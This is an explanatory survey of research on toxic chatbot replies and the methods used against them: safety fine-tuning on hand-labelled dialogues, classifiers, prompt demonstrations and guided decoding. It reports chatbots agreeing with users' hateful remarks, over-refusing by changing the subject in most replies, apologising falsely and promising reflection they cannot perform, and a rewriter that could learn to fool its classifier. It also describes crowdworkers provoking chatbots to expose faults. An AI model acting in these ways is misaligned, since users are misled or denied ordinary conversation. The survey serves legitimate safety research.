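# The cost of safety fine-tuning on hand-labelled dialogues, and the alternatives to it

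## Why chatbots produce toxic replies, and how safety training and testing work

Almost all current chatbots run on large language models, statistical models of text that developers train on huge amounts of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing contains insults, hatred and threats, which a chatbot can reproduce. Developers usually address this with safety fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on conversations whose replies people have written, corrected or marked as safe or unsafe. Researchers disagree about whether this hand labelling is worth the cost, and they have proposed several ways to use less of it.

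### Where the insults come from

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a process called decoding, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program takes a passage of existing text, checks the probability the model gave the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

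A model with only this training continues a text in the style of the text it was trained on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

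Training a model on abusive text makes it more likely to produce abusive text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity scorer over the roughly eight million web documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It rated 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. The researchers then gave several models the first halves of web sentences and sampled 25 continuations of each. For openings the scorer rated harmless, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic about 48% of the time, compared with about 50% for the much larger GPT-3. The chance that any single continuation was toxic was lower.

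*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes two forms the problem takes in conversation: the instigator effect and the yea-sayer effect. An instigator produces the harmful content itself. The paper's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, which wrote that it hated feminists and that they should all burn in hell. A yea-sayer agrees with a user's harmful statement, or answers it badly in some other way. When a tester told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women:(".

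Chatbots may learn to agree with offensive comments from the way people behave online. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, against 13% of replies to safe comments. They suspect that most Reddit users ignore an offensive comment unless they agree with it, which would skew the training data towards agreement. DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft trained on 147 million Reddit threads, was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, and so was GPT-3.

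DialoGPT's developers tried to prevent offensive replies by removing threads that contained offensive phrases from its training data. This reduced the model's use of offensive words, but it still produced insults. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained an entry from a list of 378 bad words and patterns, compared with 66% of the offensive replies by Reddit users.

These are old models. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that newer ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agree with users' contested statements far less than their predecessors did and give many more neutral answers. The tendency persists, though. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of an opinion with their replies to a user who held it. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet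 4.5. When replying to the user, models that had partly agreed with the opinion often moved to full agreement or took no stance. Models rarely moved from outright disagreement to agreement.

The remedy for a chatbot's tendency to agree depends on which stage of training introduces it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved training stages from 30 lineages of open models, where a lineage is the training path to one released model. They planted a moral verdict as the model's own earlier answer, had a simulated user push against it, and measured how often the model gave way. In most lineages, the model already gave way before any fine-tuning, and later training raised the measure in some and lowered it in others. In one model, Apertus 8B, supervised fine-tuning itself nearly tripled it, from 0.10 to 0.27. The test items concerned ordinary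 moral questions, not hateful remarks, so the result bears on toxic agreement only indirectly, but it suggests that fine-tuning can strengthen a model's tendency to agree if the example replies are too accommodating.

### What fine-tuning changes

Two of the training stages Lambert describes matter most here. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies, and preference fine-tuning trains it to give the kind of reply people prefer.

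Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token method as pretraining, with one difference: as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, only the tokens of the reply count. Call the dialogue history x and the tokens of the target reply y₁ to yₙ. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the target reply given the history:

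L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user writes that women exaggerate their problems at work, and an annotator supplies the reply "I disagree." We can treat the reply as three tokens: "I", "disagree" and the full stop. Before training, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, and it gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 in the second position. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 + 2.303 + 0.223 = 3.219, and most of it comes from "disagree".

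The model computes a raw score for each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score equals the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. The slope is −0.9 for "disagree" and +0.6 for "agree", so a training step raises the score of "disagree" and lowers that of "agree". If several such steps bring the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss falls to 1.427.

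Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, so it also affects replies to messages that no annotator has seen. Developers depend on this, because no set of dialogues can contain every insult. But a model trained on many rebukes may start to rebuke people who have said nothing wrong, a fault known as over-refusal.

Preference data adds an example of what to avoid. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) represents each item as a prompt x, a chosen reply and a rejected one. For the remark about women, the chosen reply might be "I disagree" and the rejected one "So true". Developers commonly use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The difference between two scores is used to estimate the probability that people would prefer one reply to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers then adjust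 the chatbot's weights so that it produces replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. People who compare replies don't have to write them, but they still have to decide which is better.

### Why the history matters

A chatbot's reply can be safe when read alone but unsafe as an answer to what came before. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this context-sensitive unsafety in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. Their example is "I think so" in response to a claim that all black people are violent.

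To study such cases, the researchers built DiaSafety, a set of about 11,000 message-reply pairs. They took the pairs from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots, and removed replies that were offensive on their own. DiaSafety has five categories. Offending the user, biased opinion and toxicity agreement are toxic in the ordinary sense. The other two are ignoring a user's mental or physical danger and giving unqualified medical advice. Toxicity agreement, which is the same as the yea-sayer effect, accounts for 3,210 of the pairs.

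Sun and colleagues then trained a classifier to sort the pairs, once with the user's message and once without it. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags). Removing the message cut the average F1 from 84.0 to 70.6. For toxicity agreement it fell from 94.5 to 80.9, which is still surprisingly high for a task that should be impossible without the context. This is probably because the researchers labelled this category with an automatic agreement detector, so a classifier can do well by spotting phrases such as "I agree". Outside the dataset, such a classifier would presumably flag harmless agreement too.

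They also tested three chatbots. Facebook's Blenderbot was the safest overall but not on toxicity agreement, which the researchers attributed to its training in empathy. Warmth towards the user can itself make a reply unsafe. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) also treats warmth as a possible fault in the companion app Replika. It judges each reply against the user's previous message, since validation can support one person and endanger another.

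### How researchers measure toxicity

The cheapest measure is a word list, which flags a reply if it contains a listed word or phrase. Next come scorers that read one utterance alone. The best known is the Perspective API, a service that Google is now closing down; it estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Dinan and colleagues compared both with a safety classifier of their own, on 500 utterances from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot:

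| Measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 94% | 7% |
| Perspective API | 82% | 35% |
| Single-utterance safety classifier | 70% | 49% |

The word list was nearly always right when it flagged something, but it missed 93% of the unsafe utterances. The safety classifier found the most unsafe utterances but also raised false alarms. In another test, it flagged a chatbot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine.

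Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. One widely used word list includes "twink", so a filter built on it can block ordinary conversation among gay men.

A scorer given only the reply is nearly useless for detecting yea-saying. Perspective reached an F1 of 40.8 on DiaSafety, worse than the 50.8 of random labels. A poor result was inevitable because the dataset excludes replies that are offensive by themselves. Scoring the user's message together with the reply raised the F1 to 58.3, largely because some of the messages were toxic. A firm rebuttal of a hateful message would therefore also score as toxic.

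Classifiers that read the context are the obvious improvement and are now common. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) lists Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, both language models, among the moderators that take in the conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes one way to train such a classifier. An unsafe dialogue is cut just before the first offending reply to get a safe example, and just after it to get an unsafe one, so the classifier has to learn what that reply changed.

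Classifiers that can read the earlier turns of a dialogue do not always use them well. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, wrote 60 pairs of dialogues with identical last lines, where the earlier turns made one dialogue harmful and the other a report or a protest. Their context-reading classifiers labelled both dialogues correctly in at most 3% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The classifiers flagged the harmless dialogues more often than the harmful ones. The test is small, the researchers assigned the labels themselves, and the classifiers were trained on wider harms such as gambling and fraud. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, ran Llama Guard 3 on the parts of DiaSafety that concern emotional and mental-health risk. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

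Researchers also ask a general language model to judge replies. The instructions in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) define a scale from 1, for hate speech, threats and insults, to 5, for a polite and neutral reply. All five definitions concern wording and tone, and none mentions agreement, so a chatbot that politely agrees with whatever the user says could score 5.

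Human raters can follow the whole exchange, and most of the other measures are trained on their judgements. Dinan and colleagues recommend a test in which raters read a chatbot's replies to 180 fixed conversations and say whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. The answers shift with small changes in the instructions, and the raters may differ from the people who will use the chatbot. Raters also disagree with each other. Crowdworkers in a study by Baheti and colleagues scored 0.42 for agreement on whether a comment was offensive and 0.22 on whether a reply agreed with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

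Annotators can label replies consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Three researchers who worked on the Dinan tests marked whether replies affirmed an offensive statement. They mostly agreed with one another, but all three found affirmation a poor guide to whether a reply was appropriate. For example, "I'm not sure what you mean by that" affirms nothing but leaves a hateful remark unchallenged.

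### The dispute

Critics of safety fine-tuning on hand-labelled dialogues say that it costs too much, covers too few kinds of abuse and must be repeated whenever a new failure appears. Dinan and colleagues raised part of this problem in 2021, writing that training a large model from scratch for every safety fix does not scale. They wrote that fine-tuning is more efficient, and that methods that don't change the model's weights might be even faster.

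The choice of method affects the quality of a reply as well as its safety. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) shows how versions of one model, OPT-6.7B, reply to a user who asks whether black people are genetically inferior. The untreated model answers no, but then claims that its study of genetics suggests they are. With safe example conversations in its prompt, it replies that it is "just wrong to think of anyone as inferior". The fine-tuned version calls the question a bit racist and proposes an intervention for "this friend". One sample from each is not enough to rank the methods, but it illustrates how different their replies can sound.

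There are four main answers to the dispute:

- Train on hand-labelled dialogues. People supply the examples, and the new behaviour is stored in the weights.
- Put safety text in the prompt. The model stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, and it adapts to example conversations or written rules that accompany the user's message.
- Steer generation. The model again stays frozen, and a second program alters the token probabilities during decoding, or checks replies and rejects unsafe ones.
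- Train on model-written labels. The weights change as in ordinary fine-tuning, but a language model takes over the writing, ranking or marking of replies from the human annotators.

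## The case for fine-tuning on hand-labelled dialogues

Supporters of fine-tuning on hand-labelled dialogues want the chatbot itself to produce safe replies, without a second program to check them. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that a separate safety classifier needs its own memory and computing power and makes a released model harder to share and install. Anyone who downloads the model can also leave the classifier out. They think a chatbot should, in the long run, recognise unsafe replies itself. They concede that developers can improve a separate classifier without changing the chatbot.

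Deleting offensive text from the training data would also build safety into the model, and it needs no example replies. But Xu and colleagues argue that it leaves a chatbot unprepared for abuse. The chatbot has never seen a good answer to an insult, and because chatbots often copy the user's wording, it may repeat the insult. Labelled dialogues can supply such answers. They also let a model learn from "nuanced human judgements", a benefit that *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) weighs against the cost of collecting the dialogues.

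The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Most used small chatbots: a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion weights, DialoGPT with 345 million, and several Chinese models with under a billion. The largest model was Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion. These models had little or no safety training beforehand, so the same data might improve a current chatbot much less.

### Provoking a chatbot to find its faults

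Researchers who want to label a chatbot's unsafe replies first need enough of them. Xu and colleagues got theirs by paying crowdworkers to provoke chatbots, and they called the resulting dataset Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The collection worked like this:

1. A worker starts a conversation with a chatbot and, while chatting naturally, tries to goad it into an unsafe reply. The conversation lasts 14 turns, counting both sides.
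2. The worker tags each of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, the worker also guesses how much of the population would object, from almost nobody to more than half.
3. Three other workers check the labels.

The resulting dataset has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. Annotators marked about 40% of the utterances as offensive. A third of those came from the chatbots, which gives roughly 10,000 offensive replies to learn from.

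Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, which was of little use because existing classifiers already caught obvious profanity. Xu and colleagues then advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead. After this change the chatbots gave more unsafe replies, even though the workers' own messages became less offensive. Workers also drew out more unsafe replies towards the end of a conversation, probably because they had learned that chatbot's weaknesses. A fixed list of test questions can't adapt in this way, which is a good argument for using people.

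The researchers trained a safety classifier on these dialogues together with older data. On held-out dialogues from the same collection, it reached an F1 of 80.8 for unsafe messages, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without the new data. Part of this lead is expected because the training and test dialogues came from the same workers and chatbots. A version that read only the latest message still scored 78.3, so most of the improvement came from the examples of provocation and only a little from reading the earlier turns.

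### Building safety into the training targets

Even a better classifier is a separate component from the chatbot. Xu and colleagues developed a method they call "baked-in" safety, which uses a classifier only to prepare the training data, so the chatbot can run without one.

For each training example, the classifier checks the last message in the dialogue history and the target reply. If it flags either one, the researchers replace the target with a safe reply and train on it as usual. Otherwise, they leave the example unchanged. In most of the experiments, the safe reply began "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then proposed one of 1,087 harmless topics. In one example, the user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The baked-in version suggests talking about Party City, an American chain of party shops. Ordinary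 data cleaning would have deleted this example, so the chatbot would have learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues compared baking in with data cleaning on smaller models, with 400 million weights. After a model trained on cleaned data was fine-tuned on ordinary conversation, an automatic classifier flagged 6.8% of its replies. The classifier flagged 0.2% of replies from the best baked-in model, which scored about the same on ordinary conversation.

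They then applied the method to the 2.7-billion-weight BlenderBot. Human raters judged its replies in 180 hostile conversations that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Other raters compared pairs of ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The table shows the results for two classifiers, each used once to prepare training data and once as a filter on the running chatbot. The "extended" classifier had also trained on text that an earlier classifier had labelled. The last row shows a filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

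| System | Safe replies | Preference votes against unmodified BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Standard classifier, baked in | 75.6% | 46 to 54 |
| Standard classifier as a filter | 87.2% | 45 to 55 |
| Extended classifier, baked in | 78.3% | 49 to 51 |
| Extended classifier as a filter | 83.9% | 51 to 49 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier as a filter | 94.4% | 47 to 53 |

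None of the differences in preference was statistically significant, so the added safety did not make the chatbot noticeably duller. But the choice of safe reply mattered. Raters preferred the unmodified chatbot, by 60 votes to 40, over one trained to give a bland apology for not knowing what to say.

Baking in a classifier improved safety less than using the same classifier as a filter. The baked-in model achieved about 64% of the filter's improvement over unmodified BlenderBot with the standard classifier, and about 81% with the extended one. Xu and colleagues named closing this gap as an important next step. They did not report results for a chatbot with the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier baked in, so the 94.4% in the last row is evidence for hand-labelled dialogues but not for putting safety inside the model.

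People's judgements also influenced the baked-in chatbot only indirectly. Annotators labelled the comments and messages used to train the classifier, which then selected which of the chatbot's training examples to change. Nobody wrote a reply to suit a particular conversation. When a user says that women belong in the home, unmodified BlenderBot answers "They sure do", while the baked-in version suggests talking about Piccadilly Circus. The new reply avoids agreeing with the user but doesn't challenge the remark.

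A chatbot can also change the subject too often. Xu and colleagues controlled this with a weight that set how often training drew on the altered examples. With a weight of 0.1, the chatbot almost never changed the subject in reply to Reddit messages, and an automatic classifier flagged 7.5% of its replies, compared with 10.0% for the unmodified model. With a weight of 1.5, which they chose for the human tests, the classifier flagged 0.9% of replies, but 66.1% of replies changed the subject. Many of these Reddit messages were offensive, but probably not two thirds of them. When people chatted normally with the same chatbot, it never changed the subject.

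### Answering a user who objects

Changing the subject works especially badly when the user has just complained about something the chatbot said. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, collected example replies for this situation. They took 7,049 four-utterance excerpts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, each ending in an unsafe utterance. Some workers wrote a natural objection to the unsafe utterance. Others answered the objection, with instructions to acknowledge it politely and steer the conversation somewhere friendlier. More workers then checked the 11,246 answers, and the researchers kept 7,881 of them, or about 70%.

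They fine-tuned BlenderBot on these dialogues mixed in equal weight with ordinary chat. Without this training, BlenderBot often defended itself. When a user objected that it was sexist to say women belong in the kitchen, it replied, "It's not sexist. It's biological." The fine-tuned version apologised and promised to reflect on the matter.

On the test dialogues, an automatic classifier rated 76.0% of replies safe before fine-tuning and 100% after. Crowdworkers classed 19.2% of replies as apologies before fine-tuning and about 90% after. In direct comparisons, voters picked the fine-tuned model 83% of the time as more likely to lead to a civil conversation. Its replies were also at least as engaging as the original model's. DialoGPT improved similarly, with safe replies rising from 81.9% to 99.9%.

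The 100% is less impressive than it looks. Every test dialogue ends with a user's objection, so a chatbot can score well by apologising every time. Five stock replies made up 85% of the fine-tuned BlenderBot's answers, and all five contained the words "I'm sorry, I", which appeared in only 2% of the human replies in the dataset. Ung and colleagues thought a single fixed apology would not have done as well, because the model could make some distinctions. For example, it told a frightened user that it hadn't meant to scare them.

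One variant of the training shows that a model can easily learn the wrong lesson. The ordinary chat data came with personas, short descriptions of the character a speaker was playing, but the new dialogues had none. When Ung and colleagues left the personas in, the model could treat a missing persona as a sign that it should apologise. It then used "sorry" in 25% of its replies to ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those uses were appropriate, so about 15% of all its ordinary replies contained a misplaced "sorry". After the researchers removed the personas, the word appeared in 6.1% of ordinary replies, close to the original model's 4.7%.

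The chatbot still made some misplaced apologies. In a conversation about the history of voting rights, a user learned that American women could not vote until 1920 and exclaimed that this was sexist. The chatbot apologised as if the user had criticised it. Two other conversations began with a hairdresser's insult. The chatbot answered normally when the user called it an awful thing "that she said to you", but apologised when the user called it an awful thing "to say to another person".

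The chatbot's apologies also included an empty promise to reflect on its mistake. Its weights did not change during the conversation, so it could repeat the same remark to the next user. Ung and colleagues aimed to improve how a chatbot responds to criticism, and they say they did not try to prevent the original offence. In ordinary chat, the classifier rated 97.9% of the fine-tuned model's replies safe, compared with 98.1% before fine-tuning.

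### Teaching a chatbot to disagree

A chatbot that has caused offence should apologise, but when the user has said something harmful, it needs to disagree, preferably without driving the user away. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built a much larger dataset, *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, for this purpose. They criticise canned changes of subject for disrupting conversations and shutting down harmless as well as harmful talk about race or gender.

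They had two problems to solve. No large collection of suitable conversations existed, and asking people to write thousands of cruel or unethical remarks might harm them. Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 draft the unsafe side of each conversation:

1. The researchers take a troubling situation or remark from one of three existing datasets. GPT-3 turns a situation such as "not getting treatment for my sick child" into a first-person statement; offensive posts from social media stay as they are.
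2. GPT-3 drafts a question about the statement, then an answer that persists in the bad behaviour.
3. A worker chooses or writes one or two rules of thumb that apply. These are one-sentence social norms, such as "You should look out for others."
4. The worker writes a reply based on the rules. The instructions ask for empathy, and for a better alternative to the bad behaviour instead of mere criticism.
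5. GPT-3 continues the conversation and a worker answers again, which makes six turns at most.

Workers wrote about 60% of the rules themselves and selected the rest from a list of suggestions. But even this prominent example of human labelling relied heavily on a model. GPT-3 drafted the opening question and the unsafe remarks, which make up four turns of a six-turn dialogue, and people wrote the other two.

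Kim and colleagues had workers check the dialogues several times. In each round of writing, workers proofread the dialogue and had to revise at least one utterance. They changed an average of 1.1 per dialogue in the first round and 1.7 in the second. Three workers then read each finished dialogue and reported anything incoherent, harsh or accusatory. A single report sent a dialogue back for new annotation, which happened to 13.9% of the dialogues after the first round of validation and 3.5% after the second.

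In a separate task, three workers labelled the unsafe speaker's side at each stage of the conversation as casual, needing caution or needing human intervention, and wrote a sentence explaining each choice. If any worker voted for intervention, that became the final label. Otherwise the label depended on how many workers voted for caution, from none to three, so it preserved some of their disagreement. In all, 212 workers took part. The finished dataset has 58,137 dialogues, 160,295 distinct rules of thumb and 497,043 safety labels.

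Kim and colleagues used the dialogues, together with several sets of ordinary conversation, to train a chatbot called Prost. They included the ordinary conversation because, they warn, a chatbot trained on their data alone could become too negative. One version of Prost writes a rule of thumb before each reply, and another writes only the reply. In 400 test conversations, judges preferred the rule-writing version overall to GPT-3 by 75.2% to 10.7%, and to Instruct GPT-3, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, by 59.1% to 20.2%. The remaining comparisons were ties. The test favoured Prost because, unlike the other two models, it had been trained on dialogues from the same collection.

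A fairer test used offensive comments from Reddit, which none of the three had trained on for this task. Automatic classifiers judged whether each reply agreed with the comment, disagreed or stayed neutral, and whether the reply was itself offensive:

| Chatbot | Disagrees | Agrees | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 18.6% | 41.0% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
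| Prost, rule and reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

The version of Prost that wrote rules disagreed with offensive comments far more often than any other chatbot in the test. Instruct GPT-3 also rarely agreed with them, but it stayed neutral 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues argue that a neutral answer to a hateful remark can look like approval. On that view, the hand-written disagreements taught Prost something that general instruction training had not taught Instruct GPT-3.

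The 19.3% figure for offensive replies is probably too high. Prost often repeats an idea when objecting to it, as in "It's not right to think gays are animals", and classifiers can mistake such a sentence for an insult. Kim and colleagues found negations in 88% of the replies from the version that writes rules and 72% from the other, which fits this explanation. They did not have people check how many of the flagged replies were offensive.

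Besides training the chatbot itself for safety, Kim and colleagues trained a separate model, Canary, to judge whether a conversation needs caution and to write the relevant rules of thumb. They kept it separate so that they could update it when social norms changed, without retraining the whole chatbot. Xu and colleagues had conceded that separate classifiers have this advantage.

### Correcting unsafe replies by hand

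Annotators can also rewrite bad replies. In *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) did this with 160,000 short Chinese dialogues from the social network Weibo. For each dialogue, three annotators independently marked whether the reply was unsafe, highlighted the words responsible and wrote a safe alternative that suited the conversation. When a user reports losing a wallet and the reply is "You are really stupid", the alternative is "You are so careless!"

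The annotators worked in batches of 10,000 dialogues. One of the researchers checked 100 dialogues from each batch and sent the whole batch back if more than 5% contained an error. A reply counted as unsafe if any of the three annotators labelled it unsafe, which gave 26,847 unsafe replies.

Zhang and colleagues trained a rewriter on these corrections and tested it on four Chinese chatbots, two from the CDialGPT family and two from EVA. A safety classifier flagged each chatbot's unsafe replies, and rewriting them reduced the number flagged by between 60% and 68%. They then trained the rewriter further, rewarding rewrites that the classifier rated safe and penalising drift too far from its earlier behaviour. This raised the total reduction to between 80% and 86%.

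A rewriter that learns from a classifier could learn to produce unsafe replies that the classifier marks as safe, so Zhang and colleagues also asked people to judge the replies. The annotators rated 92.6% of the replies unsafe before rewriting, 36.5% after the first version of the rewriter and 9.7% after the second. They also found the final rewrites slightly more fluent than the original replies, but a little less informative. A rewriter trained without the user's message left noticeably more of every chatbot's replies unsafe.

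These results support the claim that hand-written corrections contain useful information, but they are not evidence for building safety into the chatbot, because the classifier and the rewriter are both separate additions to an unchanged chatbot.

SafeConv also shows that human judgement reflects local politics. In one dialogue, a user asks whether China's measures against Covid-19 are excessive, and the reply suggests that they are. The dataset labels this reply unsafe and offers an alternative in which the chatbot says it has no opinion and would like to talk about something else. A model trained on such labels learns its annotators' view of what people may say, as well as their view of what is cruel. The American datasets have a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking annotators in the United States, and expected that developers would have to keep updating the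 data as language and ideas of offence changed.

### A small dataset for a large model

LaMDA tested hand labelling on a much bigger model. Thoppilan and colleagues asked people to hold 8,000 conversations with it, totalling 48,000 turns. Some conversations were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics and some were deliberate attempts to provoke an unsafe reply. Three crowdworkers then judged each reply against a list of safety objectives. A reply passed if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation. Besides toxicity, the objectives covered topics such as medical claims, financial advice and conspiracy theories.

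The researchers first used these labels to train LaMDA to predict whether annotators would call a reply in a given conversation unsafe, so the same model could both write and rate replies. They then used its ratings of safety and quality to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and trained LaMDA to write replies like those. A fairly small number of human labels thus let them select a much larger set of training examples.

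They tested the models on provocative conversations that they had held back from training. The middle column shows the models before fine-tuning, and the last column shows them after all fine-tuning, including some aimed at factual accuracy:

| Model size (weights) | Safe replies before | Safe replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

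Making the model almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only 3.2 points. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score by 9 points, putting it above the largest model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also cut the largest model's share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 4.8%. Most of this reduction came from the training for quality and safety, which alone raised the score to 94.6%. Thoppilan and colleagues stress that their improvements in safety and quality needed very little labelled data, less than 0.001% of the amount used in pretraining.

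LaMDA doesn't need a second model, but it does extra work when answering. It drafts several candidate replies, predicts a safety rating for each, discards those below a threshold and picks the best of the rest. Rating a candidate takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, but it still has to write candidates that no user will see. The published scores combine the effects of this filtering and of training on selected dialogue, so nobody can tell from them how safe LaMDA's first draft would have been.

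Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that collecting fine-tuning data is "an expensive, time consuming, and complex process". Even after training, LaMDA performed well below the crowdworkers who answered the same test conversations. The researchers also left open how fine-tuning could deal with the long tail of inappropriate replies, which are highly varied but individually rare. Most of the people they asked to provoke LaMDA found its common faults but missed the rare ones, including some that might do serious harm.

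## The case for putting safety examples or rules in the prompt

Rare faults of the kind LaMDA's testers missed often come to light only after the public starts using a chatbot. To train such a fault away, a developer has to collect new examples, run the training again and check that nothing else has got worse. Supporters of prompting say it is quicker to leave the model unchanged and add an example or a rule to the text it receives with each message. A developer could then put a correction in place the same day they find a failure.

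Meade, Gella and colleagues argue for putting safety examples in the prompt in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*. They object to both safety filters and preference training because each needs training data that includes every fault it should prevent. Their alternative relies on in-context learning, a language model's tendency to continue patterns in its prompt. If the prompt contains several hateful remarks, each followed by an objection, the model will probably object to the next one.

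### Choosing examples for each message

The researchers took their examples from the training part of Kim and colleagues' ProsocialDialog, which gave them 42,304 safety demonstrations, or example conversations with safe replies. They compared three main ways of picking demonstrations for a new message:

- Random choice ignores the message.
- BM25, a standard search formula, favours conversations that share words with the message, especially rare words.
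- A "dense" retriever uses a small neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can match two sexist remarks that have no words in common.

One of the test messages claims that the Chinese will cheat at anything if given the chance. With the dense retriever, a program builds the prompt for it like this:

1. The retriever compares the message with all the stored conversations and returns the ten closest. One of them might (to invent an example) open with a claim that all immigrants are thieves and continue with a reply asking why a few criminals should count against millions of people.
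2. The program copies out the ten conversations, closest first, with a blank line between them. Each starts with the line "A conversation between two persons." and labels the speakers Person 1 and Person 2.
3. Below these it repeats the opening line and adds the user's message, labelled Person 1.
4. It finishes with the label for Person 2 and a colon, and the model fills in the rest.

Without demonstrations, the 6.7-billion-weight version of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, called this remark racist and then said that Indians, Koreans and Chinese people were just as bad. With ten demonstrations, it gave a clumsy reply that no longer insulted anyone, telling the user to stop being so negative and adding, "The Chinese are not all cheaters."

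Meade and colleagues tested OPT models with up to 30 billion weights. They also tested two sizes each of LLaMA, another Meta family, and Vicuna, a chatbot made by training LLaMA on ChatGPT's replies. In all three families, replies generally became safer as the prompt included more demonstrations. The improvement in Vicuna suggests that prompting can make a model safer even after chat training.

Choosing demonstrations that closely matched the message helped, but less consistently. On held-out messages from ProsocialDialog, both search methods beat random choice. On DiaSafety, BM25 had no clear advantage over random choice, perhaps because each message is a single utterance, which gives the search little text to match.

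The demonstrations did not spoil ordinary conversation. When OPT-6.7B replied to harmless messages, a safety classifier rated 83.20% of its replies safe without demonstrations and 89.86% with ten. Word overlap with human replies also rose slightly for the 13-billion-parameter model. However, the largest model's replies on ProsocialDialog became longer and more alike.

### Comparing demonstrations with training

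To compare prompting with training, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-6.7B on ProsocialDialog and SaFeRDialogues. They mixed in three sets of ordinary conversation so that the model would not apologise too much. They also trained a version with Director, which Arora, Shuster and colleagues developed in *DIRECTOR* (2022) to make language models safer and less repetitive.

A Director model computes two numbers for every possible next token. The first is the usual probability, P_LM. The second, P_safe, estimates how likely the text is to be safe if that token comes next. The model learns to make this estimate from text that carries safe and unsafe labels. During decoding it combines the two:

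P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_safe(token)^γ ÷ Z

Z scales the results so that they add up to 1, and γ sets the strength of the safety estimate, which has no effect when γ = 0. Suppose a reply to a sexist remark has begun with "I", and the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6, "disagree" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.3. The safety estimates are 0.1 for "agree", 0.9 for "disagree" and 0.5 for each of the others. With γ = 1, multiplying each probability by its safety estimate gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so the final probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%. With γ = 2, "agree" falls to about 4% and "disagree" rises to 50%.

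Director acts while the model is answering, but it still needs labelled data and training. Arora and colleagues found that Director raised a small BlenderBot model's share of safe replies to toxic comments from 60.7% to 90.3%. When they froze the language model and trained only the added part, the share was 77.5%.

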